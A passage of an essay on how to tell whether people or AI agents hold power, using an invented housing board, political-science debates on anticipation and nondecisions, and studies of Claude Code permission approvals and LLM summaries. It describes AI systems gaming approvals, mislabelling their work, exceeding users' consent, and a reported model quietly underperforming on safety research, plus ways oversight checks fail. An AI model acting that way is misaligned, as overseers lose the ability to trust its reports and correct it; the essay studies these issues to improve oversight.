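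The choice of instructions can distort the answer. When Haase and colleagues scored the originality of ideas for using a bottle, prompts accounted for 36 per cent of the variation and the choice of model for 41 per cent. Another 12 per cent came from models responding differently to particular prompts. For the number of ideas, which the prompts weren't written to change, prompts accounted for only 4 per cent and models for 51. Similarly, if the city varies only the agent's tone, the model will seem to decide who gets a flat merely because the instructions about allocating flats stayed the same.

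Project Deal comes closer to the housing board's situation. Anthropic interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then let agents bargain for them without further human involvement. In two of the market's four runs, it randomly gave people a stronger or weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got an estimated $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once the analysis allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set in their interviews.

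The employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Deals by the two models scored 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point fairness scale. Asking board members whether their agent serves them well may therefore reveal very little. The comparison between aggressive and friendly bargainers is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because employees chose their own instructions but were randomly assigned a model.

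Anthropic also made both models, and a developer shapes its models through training as well as through instructions. The main difficulty in interpreting the test is therefore that a large effect from the model doesn't mean the model is beyond human control. The city would have to ask whether the developer chose the behaviour, could have predicted it and can change it. If the developer retrains the model and the preference for quick offers disappears, the developer had effective control. If it tries repeatedly and fails, Lazar's description of a system with its own power starts to fit. Lukes could still refuse to call this power, but he would have to accept that no human was exercising it.

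Sometimes neither change will have much effect. Two models may share a tendency because they learned from similar text, or every version of the agent may favour speed because of what the city's files leave out. The city should then change the files and run the test again.

### Why the remedy differs

The board's authority can be hollow in any of these cases. If the instructions settle the outcomes and a contractor wrote them, the board has lost control to the contractor. Buying a different model would waste money, because what the board needs is the right to read and rewrite the instructions and to approve later changes. If the board wrote the instructions and knows what they do, a large effect from them is good news. The developer's standing instructions may also matter, so the city should vary them separately from the contractor's if the developer allows it.

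If the developer determines the outcomes through training, new instructions from the board will achieve little. A single city may also be too small a customer to persuade the developer to change the model. It could buy from someone else, join other cities in demanding changes, or ask the national government to regulate the developer. If nobody can reliably change what the model does, the city has to give the agent less to decide. It could return the choice between speed and waiting to housing officers and leave the agent to check documents and arrange viewings. The city would remain responsible for having delegated the choice, even though it had no control over how the agent made it.

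The answer can also change without anyone at the city doing anything. A developer may replace the model behind an agent between board meetings while the agent's name and instructions stay the same. The city should keep its 200 files and run them again after every update.

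## What a high rate of human approval shows

The hypothetical housing board accepts 97 per cent of its agent's recommendations. Its members may be deferring to the agent, which would make their authority hollow. Or the agent may have learned what the members want and recommend little else, so that the board gets its way without having to insist. Both explanations predict the same approval rate, so the rate alone cannot show whether the board or the agent holds power.

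Counting conflicts only partly separates the possible explanations for a high approval rate. The board members' first views matched the agent's advice on 880 of the 1,000 files before they had read it, so they weren't deferring to it. But the views could have matched because the agent follows the board, because the members can guess what the agent will recommend, or because the cases were so clear that anyone would decide them the same way.

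### The chameleon and the satellite

Dahl ran into this difficulty when he ranked 34 US senators. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, could score as high as a leader. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. If the senator never guesses wrong, the Senate passes every bill he votes for and none he votes against, so his score is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible, even though common sense suggests that the Senate has power over him.

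A satellite is a chameleon who copies one leader. The ranking put Senators George and Hoey in the top group on both foreign policy and taxes. Nearly every seasoned observer considered George the most powerful man in the Senate. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey simply followed George, but pointed out that if Hoey had, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anyone.

On the housing board, either the agent or the members could be following the other. An agent that predicts the members' wishes and recommends accordingly is a chameleon, and a member who votes as the agent advises is a satellite. Ordinary records would show votes matching advice in both cases.

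To estimate M, the city could attach recommendations to closed files at random, so that the agent can't match them to the votes it expects. If the votes still follow the recommendations, the members are deferring. But the experiment doesn't show whether the agent follows the board in its normal work, because the agent isn't choosing the recommendations.

Dahl's solution was to treat a chameleon's votes as if the senator had done nothing. This requires observing senators before the vote, and Dahl doubted that many such observations existed for any institution. AI agents may be an exception, because a city can keep an agent's drafts and rerun the agent on the same file with one fact changed.

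### Anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich had named the general problem the "rule of anticipated reactions" in the 1930s. As Bachrach and Baratz explain, B may agree to everything A proposes even though A has no power over B, because A tailors each proposal to what B will accept. If a president sends Congress only bills that most lawmakers will like, the fact that they all pass doesn't show that he has power over Congress.

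A footnote adds a "rule of misanticipated reactions", for people who grudgingly do what they think someone else wants and later discover they were wrong. An AI agent could easily make this mistake. Suppose the board refused two ground-floor flats last year because both were damp. If the agent learned only that the board refuses ground-floor flats, it would stop recommending them. The board's refusals would then have affected every disabled tenant in the city in a way no member had chosen.

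When an AI correctly anticipates people's preferences, this can give them real influence, like the indirect influence Dahl thought New Haven's voters had. *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* notes that on this theory leaders and citizens don't need to communicate directly. But in *Who Governs?* Dahl admitted that leaders also shape the preferences they respond to, and thought that direct evidence probably couldn't yet show how much they were shaping preferences and how much they were responding to them.

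Another problem is that software that learns from approvals learns what people accept, which is not always what they want. Suppose board members check each flat's rent and size but never its distance from a school. An agent could satisfy them on rent and size, ignore schools, and have nearly all its recommendations approved. It would have anticipated the board's reactions very well while giving many families flats the members would have disliked if they had checked that distance.

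### The Citizens Action Commission

New Haven's Citizens Action Commission had an even higher approval rate than the housing board. Dahl reported that, apart from a few trivial instances, the commission never directly initiated a proposal, or opposed, vetoed or altered one from Mayor Lee and his development administrator, Edward Logue. But he thought the members were too important and too independent to be the mayor's tools. The administration shaped its proposals to fit what the members already believed, and Dahl attributed their agreement more to Lee's skill in judging what they would accept than to his persuasiveness.

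This is Friedrich's rule, so Dahl had himself made much of the case for Bachrach and Baratz's suspicion that Lee avoided proposing anything the commission would dislike. In Dahl's terms, the commission had almost no direct influence and an unknown amount of indirect influence, which can't be measured from a list of endorsements.

The endorsements helped Lee. City Ethics' *Winter Reading* quotes Dahl's judgement that they made the programme look nonpartisan, took most of the force out of partisan attacks and discouraged criticism of even its most daring parts. The article concludes that the commission was passive and had no power, but that seems hasty, because a mayor who depends on an endorsement has a reason to avoid proposals that might lose it.

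Lee had also set up the commission, and a mayor who helps choose the people who approve his plans may not need to persuade them or guess what they want. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff reads Dahl's interviews as showing that the commission was mainly a public-relations front. According to those interviews, Lee's allies wanted labour leaders and liberals among the members so that the Chamber of Commerce wouldn't run everything. Ten of the original 18 members still belonged to the Chamber.

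The most informative evidence in Domhoff's account predates the formal proposals. Logue told Dahl that he and his colleagues showed the directors of the First New Haven National Bank an early sketch for rebuilding the main downtown street. The bank would support the project only if the city "did it right" and left a nearby street unwidened. Another official recalled that the first plan was modest and that the bank wanted something really big. Dahl's book, however, credits Logue with drawing the project's bold boundaries, and says the administration then spent months testing them for "feasibility and acceptability". Domhoff thinks this is probably the most inaccurate interpretation in the book.

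The bank's conditions look like influence, though Lee and Logue may have welcomed them, since a larger project also suited an ambitious mayor. An investigator could still learn more from that meeting than from years of endorsements, because somebody stated a condition before the plan was final. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a draft that changed after a member asked a question.

The most skilful anticipation doesn't require a meeting. If Lee already knew what the bank or the commission would accept, he had no need to ask, and interviewers would have no answer to record.

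### What happened when the senators changed

If one party anticipates another's wishes, its behaviour should change when those wishes change, even without an order. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran used this idea in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, their 1983 study of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair business practices. During the 1970s the agency pursued ambitious consumer cases with little interference from Congress. At the end of the decade Congress turned against it and restricted its powers. Many observers concluded that the agency had been acting outside Congress's control.

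Weingast and Moran proposed that the agency had been doing what the senators on its oversight subcommittee wanted, so they had little reason to hold hostile hearings or cut its budget. Then the senators who favoured consumer activism left, and their successors disliked the investigations already under way. On this account, the lack of interference was not evidence of independence, because an agency that ignored Congress and one that anticipated its wishes perfectly might both go years without a reprimand.

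To test this, they measured what the senators wanted using the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gives members of Congress for their votes. They compared these ratings with the kinds of cases the agency opened from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, including consumer-credit cases. The mix of cases changed with the subcommittee's ratings, and they concluded that the agency was remarkably sensitive to who sat on the subcommittee and to its own budget.

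In *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987), Terry Moe objected that the theory explained a good deal about Congress but very little about the agency, which had its own aims and knew more about its work than the senators did. He also argued that the theory neglected other influences, including presidents, who appoint the agency's commissioners. He didn't think the statistics on the agency's cases could support such a strong conclusion.

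The agency's history gives Moe's objection some force. In 1969 a group led by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and a panel of the American Bar Association both published scathing reports on the agency, and President Nixon's appointees then began reviving it. The subcommittee and the agency could have changed together because both were responding to the same rise in consumer politics. Weingast and Moran's reasoning still seems right to me as a test of anticipation, but they couldn't control when the Senate changed or what else changed in those years.

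### Changing what the board wants

Neither Weingast and Moran nor Moe wrote about AI, but their dispute suggests a test. The overseers should change what they want, and the city should check whether the agent's proposals change to match before anyone overrides the agent. The city can choose when the overseers' wishes change, which Weingast and Moran could not do.

In the invented example, the board could lawfully give priority to either families with small children or people leaving hospital for the next few months, and it is willing to do either. A lottery selects the priority for families with small children. The board records this decision in the minutes, where the agent would normally find it, and does not change the agent's other instructions. The city then measures the share of flats that the agent recommends for families with small children. The table shows three possible results.

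| | Month before the change | First month, before any refusals | Fourth month, after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent anticipates the board | 30% | 55% | 56% |
| The agent learns only from refusals | 30% | 31% | 54% |
| The agent doesn't follow the board | 30% | 31% | 32% |

If the agent recommends 200 flats a month, a rise from 30 to 55 per cent is too large to attribute to chance, although the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 34 percentage points. An agent that responds this quickly is following the board's wishes, and we would expect a board in control to have a high approval rate afterwards. If the agent learns only from refusals, however, the board stays in control only while its members keep refusing. Members who approved everything by reflex would never get the change they had voted for.

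The approval rate becomes informative if the agent doesn't follow the board at all. If the rate stays at 97 per cent, the members are approving recommendations that ignore their own decision, but if it falls to 70 per cent, they are at least resisting.

Moe's objection still applies if something else changes at the same time, such as a press campaign about homeless children. The city could guard against this by applying the new priority in half its districts, chosen by lottery, and comparing them with the rest. It should also ask for changes that the agent has no other reason to make. If the agent's performance score rewards speed, a shift towards speed proves little, so the board should ask for more speed in one period and more choice in another. An agent that follows only the request for speed is probably trying to raise its score.

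The city should count the flats themselves rather than rely on the agent's descriptions of them, because an agent that has learned what gets approved might recommend the same families as before and call the results child-friendly. At least one change should concern something that board members rarely check. For example, if the board decides that children should live within walking distance of their school, an agent that follows the board's wishes will look up the distances, but one that has learned only how to get approvals may not.

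Passing this test wouldn't rule out deference. The agent might follow every change in the board's priorities even if the members would have approved anything it recommended. Such a board gets what it wants as long as the agent follows its priorities, but the members might not notice if a new version stopped doing so. To find out whether they would, someone has to give them a bad proposal.

### What users of Claude Code approve

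Anthropic has done something close to this with Claude Code, its coding agent, which in manual mode asks for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, the same rate as the invented board. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic published the newer figure while announcing that an automated check would replace most of the prompts, so it had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

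The 97 per cent also covers only the prompts that people saw. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Like the 9,000 matters that never reach the housing board, actions taken in that mode aren't counted in the approval rate.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, but Claude may also be better at predicting which commands a user will accept than which plans. The two explanations for the housing board's approvals also apply here.

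An experiment with 1,053 paid testers does more to separate them. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Claude hadn't tailored this command to what the tester would accept, so a tester reading carefully should have refused it. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) did. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

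The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so using both would have caught 943. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but notes that the check missed 11 per cent.

The testers' approvals are good evidence of inattention, but they probably don't measure how often ordinary users are inattentive. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. For a housing board, the equivalent test would be a closed file with an obviously wrong recommendation, mixed in with the real ones.

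Experienced users seem to supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by the time they had used it 750 times. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent, where a turn is the work Claude does between two user messages. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in.

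This is reasonable, but an interruption isn't always an act of control. Claude itself classified the reasons for the interruptions. In 32 per cent of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17 per cent they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in only 5 per cent they changed the requirements. People who didn't trust the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make those who remained look more trusting.

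Other figures are consistent with an agent that has become better at doing what people want. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the staff had only become less attentive, one wouldn't expect the success rate to rise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do in a session but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, so someone who approves every command may still have chosen what to build.

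Claude Code also stops to ask the user questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The answers are useful evidence for an investigator because they show what the user wanted before the agent made its proposal, a kind of record Dahl did not have for the senators he studied.

### When people overrule wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose written cases with the help of a chatbot's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in some cases. This half scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the doctors who received no errors. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so knowing that it makes mistakes was evidently not enough to prevent the lower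 scores.

*Bias in the Loop*, by Beck and colleagues, reports a larger experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it. A housing board that makes members write a long justification for each refusal could therefore raise its approval rate without the agent getting any better at its job.

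Software that replaces human approvers still faces the problem of anticipation, because it has to assess what the user would permit. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

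The check excludes Claude's own explanations because Claude might persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests, adding those explanations and the results of Claude's earlier actions made the check less accurate. A city could try the same with people by giving some members the tenant's request and the proposed action without the agent's argument. If they refused far more often than members who had read the argument, the city would then need to find out whether the argument had informed those members or only reassured them.

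### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar arrangement involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, which wouldn't tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision.

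The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the law would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the company that could explain it wouldn't have to.

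Whether a bank draws strongly on a score depends partly on whether the score causes its decisions. A bank that saw the same unpaid bills might have refused the loan anyway, and then the score would have predicted the refusal without causing it. This is the chameleon problem again, and a lender's refusal rate alone can't resolve it. The ruling also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it doesn't automatically cover a city that runs its own agent. A tenant's case would be closer to the ruling if a contractor produced the recommendations and the board almost always followed them.

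In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court later held that a person who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act doesn't set an approval rate above which human involvement stops being meaningful.

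These rules apply to individual decisions, whereas the changed-preferences test checks the board's control over the general pattern. A board could pass the test because the agent follows every change in the board's priorities, and still approve each file without reading it. The board would govern the city's housing, but a tenant who lost her flat might reasonably say that no human had decided her case.

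## Whether excluded options can be detected

To find out what its agent leaves out, the invented city asks independent housing officers to list the options the board should have seen. Dahl's allies would have distrusted any such list because there is no clear point at which to stop adding options. For example, it could include a houseboat for the disabled tenant, which the agent also didn't offer.

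In a 1963 passage that Lukes quotes, the political scientist Nelson Polsby points out that every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not occur. A town that builds a school, for example, has not built a hospital or a second school. If investigators are free to decide which of these alternatives matter, their results will probably reflect their own opinions. Polsby would accept choosing outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted but didn't get. He thought Dahl's methods had a reasonable chance of finding these outcomes if residents had pursued them openly. He rejected lists that outsiders drew up without regard to what residents wanted or did.

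Wolfinger thought that the idea could suit any ideology because the supply of nondecisions is endless. He also mentions a study of Seattle in which the sociologist Delbert Miller used Hunter's method and identified a power structure of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure failed. If fearful silence is a sign of domination, then somebody was dominating these businessmen, even though Miller had identified them as the city's power structure.

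Wolfinger's more serious objection is that an observer can't tell why people fail to make a demand. Suppose a theory of tenants' interests predicts that they will ask for lower rents, and they don't. Somebody may have prevented them, or the theory may be wrong about what they want. Wolfinger also cites the economist Mancur Olson, who offered another explanation, in which nobody has excluded the demand. A tenant may want lower rents but still stay at home because her attendance at a meeting will hardly affect the result.

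Lukes replies that someone may have exercised power even when this is hard to prove. He is right, but that is little help to a city that must decide whether to replace its agent.

### Starting from a grievance

Bachrach and Baratz admitted that a nondecision "is not visible to the naked eye", but they thought an investigator could observe the grievance behind it and the rules or habits that kept the grievance from becoming an issue. Requiring a grievance shortens Polsby's infinite list a good deal, because it excludes things nobody wanted, such as a houseboat in Springdale. The school administrators there did have complaints, whether or not they voiced them, so their case would still count.

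The requirement is hard to apply. In their 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz warned that questioning the people concerned would achieve little, because they might not know what had happened, want to conceal it or be preoccupied with defeat. Bachrach and Baratz commissioned a survey of Baltimore's residents, but Wolfinger found that the two men hardly used it to identify grievances.

Geoffrey Debnam criticised Bachrach and Baratz in *Nondecisions and Power*, and they replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975). They accused him of contradicting himself by claiming that Dahl's methods could detect the acts that exclude options while also calling those acts nonevents that nobody could observe. They had a point. If a clerk throws away a petition, the debate that would have followed never takes place, but a colleague could have seen the clerk do it, so an investigator can look for the clerk.

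In the same reply they conceded that their idea of interests might be too narrow for a town with no sign of dissent. They wrote that their mistake was perhaps to rely on what people themselves regard as their interests. This makes the theory more complete but somewhat easier for Polsby to criticize, because someone other than the residents may now have to say what the residents need.

Frey (1971), in *Comment*, proposed a two-step procedure. The investigator first establishes, from theory or comparison with other places, which attempts at influence to expect, and then looks for whatever prevented them. Wolfinger, in *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, conceded more than the tone of the debate would suggest. He agreed that analysts who look only at open conflict miss many exercises of power, and knew of no researcher who disputed this. Dahl, for example, had counted proposals that passed without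 opposition. Wolfinger also credited Frey with rescuing the idea of nondecisions from ideology, though both still found Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures unsatisfactory. It remained unclear whether anyone could carry out both of Frey's steps convincingly.

### Smoke in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson tried to detect excluded options in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes at length. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted against the smoke in 1949, but Gary did nothing until 1962.

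Crenson pointed to two differences. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. He concluded that for years U.S. Steel's reputation alone had kept the issue from coming up, because people expected the company to object. Later the company thwarted attempts to raise it, and when the threat of state or federal action finally forced the issue, the company influenced what the ordinance contained. It rarely intervened openly at any stage. One campaigner remembered executives who would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", then do nothing. He wished there had been a fight. Dahl's method would also have needed an open conflict to detect the company's power.

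Two cities are a small sample, and these two differed in both their employers and their parties, so either difference could explain the delay. Crenson therefore used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power or kept silent about pollution. A strong party usually held the issue back as well, since a party can't give clean air as a favour to particular supporters. Dirty air also got less attention where business development was a local concern, which counts against Dahl's view that issues rise and fall independently.

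Dahl attacked Hunter for taking reputation as evidence of power. Crenson also relies on reputation, but he argues that in Gary the company's reputation itself stopped people from raising the issue. If a councillor keeps quiet because she believes the company will retaliate, the issue stays off the agenda even if she is wrong.

The study fits Frey's procedure well. East Chicago gives a reason to expect that people in Gary would have acted, and U.S. Steel's reputation is the suspected obstacle. But Baldwin's objection about jobs also applies. If Gary's steelworkers believed that cleaner air would cost them their jobs, they may have preferred the smoke without anyone suppressing the issue.

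Comparing Gary with East Chicago can't fully separate the two explanations, U.S. Steel's power and the risk that demanding clean air posed to jobs. If one mill in East Chicago had closed, the others might have carried on, while Gary depended mainly on one company. That dependence gave U.S. Steel its power and probably also put more jobs at risk. The explanations also overlap, because a company that can close the mill has some control over that risk. A survey in the 1950s could have asked Gary's residents what they wanted done about the smoke if their jobs were safe, and what they wanted if they weren't. A large difference between the answers would have shown that fear for their jobs was holding them back, but not whether the fear was justified.

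### Running the same case again

Crenson needed a second city for comparison because he couldn't observe what Gary would have done in the 1950s without U.S. Steel. With an AI agent, it is fairly easy to rerun a case with one factor changed, provided the city using the agent has kept the tenant's letter, the database as it stood that day, the agent's instructions and access to the same version of the model.

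The invented tenant asked for a lift when there was an empty ground-floor flat in her building. Suppose the city runs her case 50 times, and the agent never includes the flat among the options. Someone suspects this is because the agent's performance score falls whenever a tenant moves, so the city removes that penalty and runs the case another 50 times. The agent still doesn't include the flat. The city then restores the penalty and adds the floor of every flat to the database, and the agent includes the flat in 46 runs out of 50. The missing data explains nearly all of the omission, and the city learns this without interviewing anybody.

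This partly answers Wolfinger's objection that when an expected demand doesn't appear, one can't tell whether something blocked it or the expectation was wrong. Here the city can remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the option appears. If the flat never appeared, whatever the city changed, the officers would have to consider whether it was a workable option.

Logs can also help detect excluded options, because an agent's software can record what it searched for, what the search returned and what each draft contained. If the flat is in the search results and the first draft but not in the final file, the agent found it and dropped it, and the log will show when. A city council has no comparable record of ideas that a member considered but decided not to mention.

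But a log contains only what the agent found or wrote down. If the ground-floor flat never came up, an investigator has to learn about it from somewhere else. Even when the log gives a reason for dropping an option, that reason may not be why the agent dropped it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Reruns are better evidence than stated reasons because they don't depend on the agent's account of itself, although an agent might behave differently if it could tell that a case was a rerun.

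### Four models read the same letters

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on 1,260 real comments that Americans had sent to the US Department of Agriculture about a rule on what food shops must stock to accept food benefits. Four models each sorted all the comments using five differently worded prompts.

On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand, each of the four models correctly told support from opposition between 93 and 96 per cent of the time on average. But the models differed in how they sorted the comments by theme. One used an average of 137 themes and another used 237. All four agreed on the main theme of only 18 comments, and for 78 per cent of the comments they produced three or four different themes. An official who tested only whether the models could tell support from opposition would have concluded that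 they were interchangeable.

Changing the model altered the theme labels more than rewording the prompt did. On a scale where 1 means two sets of labels are identical and 0 means they have nothing in common, the same model's labels under two different prompts scored 0.13 on average, while labels from two different models scored 0.03. Part of this gap comes from vocabulary, since "food access" and "healthy access" count as different labels. But when the researchers grouped labels by meaning, different models' labels still tended to fall into different groups.

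The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had devised for the same comments. The models now agreed fully on 30 per cent of comments, up from 1 per cent, and the share with three or four different themes fell to 12 per cent. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. This is persuasive, because a point that fits none of the 17 categories has to be put under one of them or left out. Still, officials may need a fixed list to compare one year's comments with the next, and human experts drew up this one.

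Najera and colleagues also had one person label 40 of the comments without seeing the models' labels. One comment came from a trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin, who described hunger in a county where many families depend on small local shops. The models labelled it with variations on access and nutrition. The reader's label was that the rule would make food insecurity worse, which no model had suggested. After seeing the models' labels, the reader revised 21 of the 40. Twelve revisions moved towards something a model had proposed, and nine introduced an idea that was absent from both the reader's and the models' original labels. Another reader might have produced quite different counts, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between models. They do suggest that a housing board should have somebody read a few tenants' letters before seeing the agent's summary of them.

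### Who drops out of a summary

Different summaries may still include everybody in some form, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined whether they do. In its main benchmark, 18 models summarised the opinions of 300 Americans on each of ten public questions. To score so many summaries, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people, who each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary partly by how well it represented that opinion. They then trained a small model to predict such ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

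The researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI was changing people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The tariff gap is about as large as the difference between the best and worst models in the main benchmark.

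People are often wrong about how unusual they are, so the researchers also used software to find answers unlike the others. One person thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Another used AI to help ferment kombucha. The average gap for these answers was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. Fewer than one in ten people in the two minorities belonged to both, so the models were underrepresenting two largely different sets of people.

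The scoring model's ratings matched human ratings only moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.48, and it is hard to picture what a difference of 0.03 means in practice. It is also unclear how much of the gap is a fault. A short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave things out, and a conscientious human clerk might also leave out the mention of kombucha. But a rare point can still matter to the person deciding. If 299 tenants complain about the bins and one smells gas, a summary that gives each subject space in proportion to the number of letters could barely mention the gas, and someone could die as a result.

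A city could check its own agent by tracing each statement in a summary back to the tenants who made it, then seeing which tenants are missing. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) develops a similar method for parliamentary debates. It extracts what a summary attributes to each speaker and measures whom the summary includes, whom it omits and whose words it attributes to someone else.

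### Points that no model raises

In the studies of summaries, the models had the missing material in front of them, but an agent that drafts options also has to think of them. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this ability. It gave models 558 rules that US agencies had proposed, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with what members of the public had sent in.

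Given a plain request, the five models each raised between 27 and 40 per cent of the points that people had made. Those points came from many people, and one person writing alone would miss most of them too. When the researchers asked four of the models to play seven kinds of commenter and pooled the results, the models covered between 46 and 60 per cent, mostly because they wrote far more.

The types of claim that were missing are more informative than the total. Outright opposition to a proposal made up about 5 per cent of the models' claims and 30 per cent of people's. Arguments from personal experience made up under 1 per cent of one model's claims, compared with about 6 per cent of people's. Around three quarters of the trade unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models'. Four of the five models also showed less agreement with unions than with any other group,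 and telling them to argue like union advocates didn't remove the gap. Other human commenters also agreed less with unions, but the models' agreement was lower still.

Those five models came from only two developers, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the result limits what a city can learn by running a case again with a second model. If the second model proposes the ground-floor flat, the city has found an omission, but if it doesn't, the city has learned little, because both models may omit the same kind of option. The large differences between models that Najera and colleagues found are compatible with the shared gaps that Spangher and colleagues found, because models can sort the letters they are given in many different ways and still all omit something the letters don't mention.

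This exposes a weakness in the procedure Najera and colleagues recommend. They would use disagreement between models to decide which comments a human should read, which is a sensible use of limited time. But when every model misses the same point, no disagreement will alert a reader to it. Officials should therefore also read a random sample of comments.

### AI and public comments in the United States

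Spangher and colleagues count at least seven US federal agencies that report using AI tools to help analyse comments on proposed rules. The Department of Health and Human Services piloted large language models and in 2024 published guidance that, as Najera and colleagues describe it, centres on human review. Officials still write the rules, but these tools can affect what they believe the public said, particularly when there are too many comments for anybody to read.

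The law gives outsiders an unusual advantage in detecting excluded options. An agency must invite "data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones, and most of the comments are public. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used AI to match the claims in them to the agencies' replies. They linked about 18 per cent of the comments to a reply. They tested the method on a 2017 dispute over internet regulation in which the Federal Communications Commission had, unusually, cited individual comments. It recovered 88 per cent of about 1,200 links that an earlier researcher had identified.

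Unanswered comments give an investigator somewhere to start, and they satisfy Polsby's condition because the people who wrote them had said what they wanted. If an agency's AI tool left out a whole line of argument, a critic could find the original letters and show them to a court or a journalist. But a missing reply doesn't prove that anyone suppressed the comment. Organised campaigns send thousands of nearly identical letters, agencies don't have to answer insignificant points, and the matching could have missed some replies.

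Tenants' letters to the housing board are private, so the invented city would have to give an auditor access to them. In either case, the record includes only people who wrote. A resident of Gary who thought it hopeless to complain about U.S. Steel would not have sent a comment, and an auditor could not learn of her by comparing letters with replies.

### What would settle the dispute

The pluralists' claim that what counts as a nondecision depends on who is investigating could be tested in a city. No one in this debate proposed the following test for AI; it is an inference from their arguments.

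The city would need two teams with different sympathies. The landlords' association could choose one and the tenants' union the other. Each team works alone from the original letters and building records, and lists the workable options that the agent left out of the same 50 invented files. Suppose the first team finds 24 missing options and the second finds 20, with 16 on both lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches in much the same way. If the teams search independently and every option is equally easy to find, the likely total is

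24 × 20 / 16 = 30

The teams have found 28 different options between them, so perhaps two remain undiscovered. Fairly few options would be missing, and people who disagree about housing policy would largely agree on what they are.

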